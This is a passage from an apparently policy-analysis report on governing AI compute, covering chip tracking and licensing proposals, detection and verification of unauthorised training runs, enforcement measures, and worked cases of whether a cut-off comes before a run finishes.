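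The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions they could of course do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

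Foster has an interest in the bill, and his account is hearsay. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account more credible, at least for basic tracking of customers who cooperate. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes several methods that could be in place in about a year. The association's doubts are more persuasive for a system meant to withstand a determined state, because nobody has tested one.

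### Licences that a chip needs in order to run

To cut off chips that somebody has already bought, the controls must be able to stop them. Under one proposal, each chip would need a fresh licence from time to time:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence that contains this number and allows a certain amount of calculation or a certain period of use.
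3. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits. The random number prevents anyone from using an old licence again.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it works. When nothing is left, it slows down or stops until a new licence arrives.

The length of the licence then largely determines how long it takes to cut off the chips. If the issuer refuses to renew 30-day licences, the chips run for 15 more days on average and up to 30, so 10,000 H100s could still finish a 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP. With one-day licences, they could do at most another 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the run. Shorter licences also make the chips more dependent on the issuer. A fault in the issuer's system could stop every data centre that uses one-day licences within a day.

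*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for the circuits that would count calculations and enforce an allowance. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the transistors in an H100. If an attacker disables one block, the others still work, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface.

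Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect, but if it fails, the whole control fails, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest design reuses the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest design against an attacker, because engineers built the counters to find faults and because software can reach them.

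Intel has already sold server processors with features that only a paid licence unlocks, and Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several users slows down if it cannot obtain a licence. These licences are mainly meant to make ordinary customers pay, and no working prototype exists of a licence system that could withstand a hostile owner. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

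Nvidia could probably add a weak version to chips it has already sold by updating their built-in software, but only if the owners installed the update. Owners planning a run that the licence would stop are the most likely to refuse. A strong version needs new circuits and therefore new chips.

### Limits on which chips may be linked

Since training needs far more communication between chips than answering questions does, a control could restrict the links instead. US rules did a version of this from October 2022, barring exports to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with very fast links. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, an H100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second rather than 900. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test and restricted the H800 too. The slower links were still fast enough for DeepSeek to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s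 in less than two months.

A stricter proposal would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, and very slowly with all the rest. If the set were one rack of 72 Blackwell chips (about 180 H100e), the rack could still run most finished models but would need more than five months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

How slow the outside links would have to be depends on the training method. The chips in the thousand offices calculate 94% of the time if they exchange compressed updates every 100 steps over connections of 10 billion bits per second. If the limit were 100 million bits per second, each exchange would take 40 minutes instead of 24 seconds, and the chips would calculate only 13% of the time. The limit would barely affect chips used to answer questions, because even 128 of them need less than a million bits per second for that. The offices could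 get back to 60% by exchanging updates every 1,000 steps, with some further loss of quality. Improvements in low-communication training would therefore gradually weaken any such limit.

Data centre operators can already divide chips into groups that cannot communicate with one another, which keeps customers' work separate, but the operators control those settings. A limit that the owner could not change would need secure circuits like those for licences, and it would be similarly hard to apply to chips already in use.

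### How long before most chips have a control

When the stock of chips grows fast, new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has a certain control, chips with the control make up half of the world's capacity after about nine months. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, this takes about 20 months.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that deploying it widely enough would take another four years.

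| Control | Does it exist? | Can it go on chips already sold? | Time until most of the stock has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check based on signal delay | Yes, for owners who cooperate | Yes, if the owner installs the software | Under two years if all new chips have it from the end of 2027 |
| Licence to run | Only in weak commercial forms | A weak version, with the owner's help | About 2 to 5 years at current growth, or 5.5 to 8 for wide deployment |
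| Limit on link speed | Yes, Nvidia built it into the H800 | Only weakly, through software | About nine months after all new chips have it |
| Fixed set of partners | No secure version | A weak version, with the owner's help | Probably similar to a licence |

These times assume that every chip maker takes part. They also measure progress by the share of the stock, which matters little to a project that needs only 10,000 chips. If every new chip had a secure licence system from January 2027, which is impossible, the chips sold before then would make up less than 2% of the world's capacity four years later. But even if 9% of those older chips were lost each year, about 34 million H100e would still be working, over 3,000 times as many as a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs. Controls in new chips would therefore do little to prevent a small unauthorised run for many years unless somebody also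 kept track of the old ones.

### Objections and replies

Critics fear that a mechanism built to disable chips would become a target for hackers. The same flaw could exist in millions of identical chips, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could control them all. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against "kill switches" on these grounds and pointed to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 so that officials could decrypt phone calls. Within a year a researcher found that users could block this access, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

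The objection is much stronger against licences than against delay-based location checks, which do not let anyone switch a chip off. A licence system could reduce the danger by requiring signatures from several independent organisations, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Ansari argues that the controls need not stop owners from tampering if tampering leaves visible traces, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, but such traces only help where inspectors can get in.

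A government that issued the licences could also abuse its power by threatening another country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. American policy can shift quickly, as its changes of direction over the H20 and H200 show. If several countries had to approve a cut-off, none could carry out such a threat alone, but any of them could protect an unauthorised run by refusing. Location checks raise privacy worries as well. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that delay checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A rough location does reveal much less than a record of what a chip calculates.

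Controls could also cost chip makers sales. In July 2025, about two weeks after the US government had promised to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-down functions in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The CAIS Action Fund expects location checks to increase exports overall, since officials could approve more sales if they could see where the chips went. That is plausible for Malaysia or the Gulf states, where the main worry is diversion, but less so for China, because the US and Chinese governments already restrict sales there for other reasons.

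Buyers who distrust American chips may turn to Chinese ones, and American licensing could not stop them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that allowing H200 sales helped Chinese developers in the short term without changing China's efforts to replace foreign chips. If so, giving up controls would not keep Chinese customers for long. But controls in American and Taiwanese hardware are useful only while the United States and Taiwan supply most advanced chips. Ansari warns that developing and spreading the controls a treaty would need most could take about as long as this dominance will last.

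## How an unauthorised run would be found and shut down

Controls built into new chips will take years to reach most of the world's hardware. Until then, stopping an unauthorised run depends on people finding it and getting somebody to switch it off.

To find an unauthorised run, investigators must establish that a site exists, that it holds AI chips, and that the chips are being used for forbidden training. A satellite photograph of a huge new building proves that the site exists, but the building may be half empty, or its chips may be running a chatbot rather than training a model.

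| Finding | Main evidence | Time to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A site exists | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | Days or weeks for a large site, possibly much longer for a small one |
| It holds AI chips | Cooling and power equipment, sales records, an inspector's count | Days with an inspection, over a year if the records are in dispute, as at Megaspeed |
| It is training something forbidden | Sensors at the site, the operator's records, insiders | Seconds to hours with sensors in place, otherwise weeks to years |

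### What outsiders can see

The best public record of AI data centres is a database kept by Epoch AI, which finds sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide (90% interval 30% to 79%), up from about 15% in November 2025. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the database mostly covers the United States and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024. A government with its own satellites and access to electricity records should be able to do better.

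Analysts can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite photographs by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment also indicates how much computing the building can support. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. The match is not usually that close, but Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power a site's computers can draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

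Estimating the number of chips at a site from its power usually requires an assumption about which chips it has. Unless the owner has announced what it installed, Epoch AI assumes the site has the chips the company was buying at the time. Permits show what a company plans to build, which may change. Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images soon afterwards showed 33 of them giving off heat.

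Large sites become visible long before they can be used for training. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and their free images are sharp enough to show cleared ground. A gigawatt site takes at least another year to build after the ground is cleared.

Small sites attract fewer news reports, and their power use and cooling look much like those of other buildings. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100-megawatt site can hold the equivalent of roughly 67,000 to 120,000 H100s, depending on the chips, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in two to five days. A thousand H100s draw only about 1.5 megawatts, and running them for a month would be enough to break the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues.

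Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Enforcing their limit of 16 H100e would therefore depend mostly on sales records, compulsory reporting and police work.

Even a complete map of data centres would not show who is using them. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company rents a site, or how much of it, because the contracts are secret.

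### Recognising forbidden training

Sensors that are already in place can detect training within seconds. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU drew while it was idle, training or answering questions. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and question-answering periods, so that it would flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson deliberately disguised. When training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

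It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could reduce this number by looking for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large run uses thousands of them. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work, which inspectors would have to supervise.

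Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run approved models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. If a site is banned from training, any sign of training is a violation. If some training is allowed, inspectors also have to establish how much the site has done, which Lui considers technically harder, but useful training could continue.

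Cryptography may help inspectors check sites that are allowed to run only approved models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Each proof covers only its own answer, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' capacity to rule out other uses.

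### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that operators declare what their chips have done, and that inspectors check that this work is permitted and accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Inspectors also have to check that no large group of chips is missing from the declarations. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, and think each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

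| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip has done | Buyers may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions exist, but none is proven against a hostile state |
| Network taps | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
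| Power meters and similar sensors | A check on the total amount of work | Analysis needs separate, trusted computers | Early experiments, such as Kimpson's |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of hidden sites or forbidden runs | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts that justify a closer look | People may lie successfully | Could start with little preparation |
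| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Other countries may be unable to check it | Already in use |

Inspections are part of several layers rather than a separate one, because somebody has to install the sensors, protect them from tampering and count the chips. A refusal to admit inspectors can also be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that a regime could presume any party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other states could then act without first proving what the chips were doing.

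The six layers are poorly suited to enforcing the low limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to separate small violations from noise. If inspectors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5%, and the chips run at 40% utilisation, they do about 10^26 FLOP in a month. The margin of error is then 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the threshold for the proposed ban. The same accuracy would be more than enough to detect a run of 10^26 FLOP.

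It is very hard to say how much whistleblowers would help. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small community. If 500 people knew of a forbidden run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance of at least one report that month would be over 99%. But the physicist David Grimes calculated a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year in a 2016 study of conspiracies that were eventually exposed. At that rate, the chance of a report from 500 people would be 0.2% in a year. Grimes's rate looks low partly because he counted everyone who might have known the secret, and because most of those people had no reward or protection to encourage them to report it.

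Legal protection and rewards could lead more people to report unauthorised runs. California's SB 53 already protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Congress created that programme in July 2010 and its rules took effect in August 2011, so even a fairly simple scheme took about a year to set up.

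A tip or an intelligence report may also take time to confirm. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. International inspectors first visited it six months later.

### What could start now

A survey by David (in Somerville), *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to restart. David is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but the assessment agrees with that of Baker and colleagues, who expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more work is done.

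A complete shutdown would be easy to check, at least at known sites. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off, and a large data centre still giving off heat would be in violation whatever it was computing. But a complete shutdown would also stop every AI service that runs on those chips, which is a lot to give up for a pause in training.

Researchers are working on cheaper options. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that rival countries could quickly add to existing data centres. The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology.

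### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The draft agreement combines several of these methods. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100e on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. By the same date, it would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and then update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

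Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. The definition of a cluster also includes chips in different places that are networked to work together, so a thousand networked offices with eight H100s each would count as one cluster of 8,000 chips, although each office is below the limit.

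Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer if there is nowhere to put them. As an alternative, they suggest giving sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents 10 days to comply and those above 10,000 another 30 days. This would bring the largest sites under monitoring sooner but give states more opportunity to hide smaller ones.

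Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras, sensors and repeat runs of declared work. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. If the inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

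The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. That would be too slow to stop a run at a large site, because 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Catching such a run would require permanent monitoring, while visits would be more useful for finding undeclared chips.

A party that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve it, and the article that sets up the council requires consensus for proactive decisions. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council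 vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors must then get inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the country. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use even a well-designed procedure.

Scher and colleagues, like Davidson, acknowledge that a country that keeps its chips could break an agreement quickly. If everyone dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal allows chips to remain so that people can keep using existing AI, and relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

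### Court orders, power cuts and seizure

Once somebody with the necessary authority has decided to act, stopping the machines can take very little time.

| Measure | Who can order it | Time from order to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge | Hours or days, if the operator obeys |
| Withdrawal of a licence | A regulator | Hours or days, if the operator obeys |
| Power cut | A government or grid operator with legal authority | Minutes, or a day or two if backup generators keep running |
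| Network cut | A government, through network operators | Minutes to hours, but a run at one site may continue |
| Seizure | Police, usually with a warrant | Hours once they enter |

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, sometimes on the day of the request. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. But the judge needs a legal basis, and few laws provide one for stopping a training run. SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million.

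Established companies tend to obey regulators quickly. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day. The order concerned personal data, and OpenAI did not have to switch off any chips. OpenAI made changes and restored the service four weeks later.

If an activity needs a licence, a regulator may be able to stop it without going to court. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, about a week after an informant reported that operators were sleeping on duty. The commission had its own inspectors at the plant but learned of the problem from the informant. American AI developers do not need a comparable licence to train a model.

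Power cuts are a more forceful option. On 18 June 2021 the authorities in Sichuan, a Chinese province with cheap hydropower, ordered the closure of 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines by 20 June and told power companies to stop supplying them. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely. The law covers grid emergencies, so using the equipment against an unauthorised training run would need separate authority. Data centres have backup generators, often with fuel for a day or two, so an order that covered only the grid connection could leave 10,000 H100s running long enough to do another 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

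Cutting external network connections is also quick, but it mainly affects runs spread across several sites. Chips in a single hall exchange data over local links, so training there could continue even if its operators lost remote access.

Seizure is the surest way to keep the chips from being used again. If police also take the storage, they may deprive the operators of the partly trained model, provided no copy exists elsewhere. Building a case is slow, however. In September 2019 about 650 German police officers raided CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker that hosted criminal websites. The investigation had taken nearly five years, partly because prosecutors wanted to show that the operators knew what their customers were doing. A government could also take chips from an owner who has done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could do this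 under its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

### When a state refuses

No court or police force can shut down a run that a state protects. The draft agreement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Sanctions would not switch off the chips, and both measures can be slow even when the procedure is already in place. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used an existing mechanism to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran, and the sanctions returned after the required 30 days. Ten thousand H100s would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time.

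Some states would not join an agreement. Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team argue that it could still work if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to the cloud. The members could make a project outside the agreement harder to start and easier to notice, but they would have much less leverage over a country that already had enough chips.

A threat of force can work faster. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Reaching agreement in two weeks took a confrontation that could have led to nuclear war. An unauthorised training run would also be harder to identify from the air than a missile site, because a photograph of a data centre does not show what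 its chips are doing.

Syria's secret nuclear reactor is a closer parallel. In spring 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs from inside the building. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, so President Bush declined to bomb it. Israel destroyed it in September, about five months after sharing the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not conclude that the building was very likely a reactor until May 2011. Governments could disagree in the same way about whether the chips in a secret data centre were being used to break an agreement, and the disagreement could last many times longer than a training run.

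Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Such threats might discourage a state from starting a run. To stop a run by sabotage, a government must be sure enough of its evidence to risk retaliation, and the Syrian case shows that this decision may not be easy even against a much weaker opponent.

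### Runs without an off switch

If a training run is spread across machines with many independent owners, no single operator can be ordered to stop it. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, called this the "No-Off Problem" in a 2024 paper on decentralised training. Each owner can withdraw their own machines but cannot make the others do the same, and if the network pays participants, new participants may join. Stopping the run would therefore require either a collective decision by the owners or action against many of them, possibly in many countries.

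Long nevertheless argues that decentralised training would reduce the overall risks from advanced AI, because outsiders could see how the model was being trained, participants would share control, and access would not depend on a few companies. Long has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the point about openness has some merit. A project that recruits strangers in public reveals itself almost at once, so the authorities would find it quickly. Openness would help them much less in stopping it, and participants who can all see a danger may still disagree about whether to quit.

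The problem is less severe for the networks that exist today. Covenant-72B had only about 17 participants contributing at a time. If authorities had removed 12 and nobody had replaced them, the other five would have needed about 270 days instead of 80. Each participant's chips were also above the draft agreement's limit, so the chips would have had to be listed on a national register.

A much larger network could recover from a government crackdown, as bitcoin's did after China's in 2021. China's share of reported mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, and the network's total computing speed dropped by about half. The speed recovered by the end of the year as miners elsewhere added machines, and Chinese mining had reappeared in the figures by September, at 22% of the total. A training network would probably recover more slowly, because bitcoin machines hardly need to communicate with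 one another, whereas a replacement node for a run like Covenant-72B needs several expensive AI chips and a fast connection.

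## Whether the cut-off comes in time, in four worked cases

An unauthorised run finishes if those behind it can gather the chips and complete the training before somebody finds the run and cuts it off. The table applies this test to a barred customer, a defiant company, a volunteer network and a state. Days count from the decision to start. Most of the durations come from real cases, but they are still assumptions, and changing one can reverse the result.

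| | Barred customer | Defiant company | Volunteer network | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 rented H100s | 100,000 H100s of its own | About 280 owners with eight B200s each | 500,000 hidden H100e in one cluster |
| Target (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Time to gather (*g*) | 60 days | 3 days | 340 days | 365 days |
| Length of run (*r*) | 29 days | 29 days | 100 days | 6 days |
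| First evidence (*e*) | Day 60 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 270 |
| Time to deny (*d*) | 18 days | 7 days | 365 days | 150 days |
| Run would finish (*g* + *r*) | Day 89 | Day 32 | Day 440 | Day 371 |
| Cut-off (*e* + *d*) | Day 78 | Day 7 | Day 365 | Day 420 |
| Result | Stopped at 62% of target | Stopped at 14% | Stopped at 25% | Finishes |

### A barred customer

The customer waits 60 days for a cluster, which is typical of late 2026, and then needs about a month to train. The provider gets its first evidence when the rental begins. It then takes two weeks to establish that the customer is barred and four more days to act, as long as Microsoft took with Nayara. The customer loses access to the chips eleven days before the run would have ended.

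The wait for chips doesn't affect the result, because the evidence appears only once the wait is over. The cut-off comes in time only if the provider can notice the evidence and decide to cut off access within 29 days. If the provider took 50 days, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit, the run would finish three weeks before the cut-off.

A provider could give itself more time by counting chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A warning at a quarter of 10^25 FLOP would come after about a week of training and leave three weeks to act. Power monitoring could be faster still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most disguised runs within a day, and finds that disguising a run takes a lot of extra compute.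 But the provider can't learn from either method whether the customer is allowed to train, so an identity check before the contract starts would be more useful than either.

### A defiant company

This company already owns a working cluster and announces that it will go ahead. It needs only a few days to switch the chips to the new run, and limits on sales and rentals do not affect it. If a judge orders it to stop within a week and it obeys, it will have trained for four days and done 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far short of its target but 14 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

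Suppose instead that the company may keep training until a court has heard both sides. The US Supreme Court took 55 days to rule on the seizure of the steel mills, and this run would finish on day 32. The result therefore depends on whether the law lets an authority stop the machines before the hearing. If the company ignored an order, the authorities could cut the power or send in the police, which would probably delay the shutdown by days rather than weeks.

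A larger cluster would leave much less time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e. If all of it worked on one run, it could do 10^26 FLOP in two days, and an order that took a week would come too late.

### A volunteer network

The pool that trained Covenant-72B did about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take four and a half years. To finish in 100 days, the pool would have to grow about 17-fold. That would take 11 months if it grew 20-fold a year, Epoch AI's long-run trend for decentralised runs, or 21 months if it grew fivefold a year, the rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

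Because the network recruits in public, the authorities know about it from the start and have about a year before training begins. The assumption that they need a year to act is a guess. They would have to reach about 280 owners, perhaps in dozens of countries.

If the authorities reached only half of the owners, the rest would complete the remaining three quarters of the run in 150 days instead of 75, or sooner if new owners joined. Acting earlier would not help much by itself. Halving a network that grows 20-fold a year sets it back by less than three months, and halving one that grows fivefold a year sets it back by about five. To stop the run, the authorities would also have to keep new owners from joining, which controls on chip sales could help them do.

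### A state

The state sets chips aside during the year before an agreement takes effect and starts training on the day it does. Other governments find the first evidence after nine months and take five months to act, about as long as Israel took to bomb the Syrian reactor after sharing photographs of it. By then the training run has been over for seven weeks. To act in time, they would have needed the evidence by about day 220, while the state was still collecting chips.

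Spreading the chips out would barely change this. If the state split them across 50 sites with slow links between them, it would need about twice the compute to train an equally good model, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from scattering. The run would take 13 days instead of six, and the cut-off would still come more than a month too late.

The state also wouldn't need the whole stockpile. If it collected chips at the same pace after the agreement began, it would have about 125,000 after three months, enough for 10^26 FLOP in just over three weeks. Governments that needed five months to act would be too late even if they had evidence on the first day.

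*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries and measures the deadline differently. A country that secretly resumes development succeeds when it catches up with a rival that is still pausing. In the main example, the cheating country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the country's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

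Both countries' chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time inspectors have to find the violation. A country that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

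Gan also calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the example, a 32% chance of discovery before the cheater catches up is enough, although 68% of attempts would still succeed. As the deadline shrinks, the monitoring needed becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. At half the monitoring cost, this would happen after about 32 months, which is still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

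The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, and Gan says there is no evidence for the most important of them. But even without those values, it is plausible that the deadline gets shorter as chips accumulate, which is close to Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to the same plan.

### The case that control can last

All of these results assume today's chips and training methods. Researchers disagree about whether governments could keep control of compute for long. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest argument that they could:

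1. The most capable models need huge amounts of compute.
2. Compute is easier to detect, measure and withhold than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy.
3. A handful of companies make the chips and the machines needed to produce them.
4. Governments can therefore use compute to see who is training large models and to enforce rules on them.

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that nobody can acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips involved without attracting attention. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* extends the argument to training spread across many sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the magazine that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A secret builder would also have to lay a lot of fibre between the sites, and the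 next generation of models will need even more chips.

The most capable models of the day need huge amounts of compute, but not every dangerous model does. Sastry and colleagues list small specialised models and progress in algorithms among the limits of their approach, and recommend not applying it to small-scale computing.

Smaller runs are also harder to detect. Heim and Pilz's point about fibre is weaker for reinforcement learning, where sites exchange less data. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well.

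Concentrated ownership of compute makes a cut-off easier only if the owners comply. A few large owners can easily refuse a barred customer, but a defiant company or state may be one of those owners. Governments could use the few suppliers to monitor everyone else, but they have been slow to do so, as the long delay over American customer checks shows.

### The case that control will erode

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made the opposite argument in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The argument has four premises:

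1. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers until governments have to raise it.
2. Developers learn to do more with less compute, so abilities that once took a huge run soon fall below the threshold.
3. New methods can improve a model without a larger training run.
4. Developers may be able to divide a run among many sites, each too small for the rules to cover.

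Ball concludes that compute thresholds will not last and that governments should assume they do not control AI. Trying to control it could drive development underground, as the war on drugs drove the drug trade underground.

Falling compute prices are a problem for rules meant to spare small firms, but such rules can adjust. Later versions of SB 1047 applied only to training runs that passed a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million, so the amount of compute a run could use without being covered would have risen as prices fell. There is no similar reason to raise the limit in a ban meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

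As evidence of efficiency gains, Ball points out that GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and that 18 months later models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks. That is about 200 times fewer parameters, but training compute fell by less because developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7 × 10^23 FLOP, around 30 times less than GPT-4. A 30-fold fall in 18 months is still about tenfold a year.

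The example of a new method is OpenAI's o1, an early model that improves when it has more time to reason. Ball thinks SB 1047 would probably not have covered it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, replies that very long reasoning also takes a lot of compute. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons on a large cluster, inspectors may already be watching that cluster.

Ball was unsure whether divided training would ever work across different owners or mixed chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained on chips with different owners, and Google has trained small models on mixed chips. But a divided run needs at least as many chips as an undivided one, and usually more. Rules can also count linked sites together, as the American rule of November 2026 does.

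Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, makes a broader objection. Mueller argues that what people call AI is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that large-scale machine learning has been part of it since the rise of the internet. To govern AI as such, a government would have to control nearly all computing, so Mueller recommends regulating particular applications instead.

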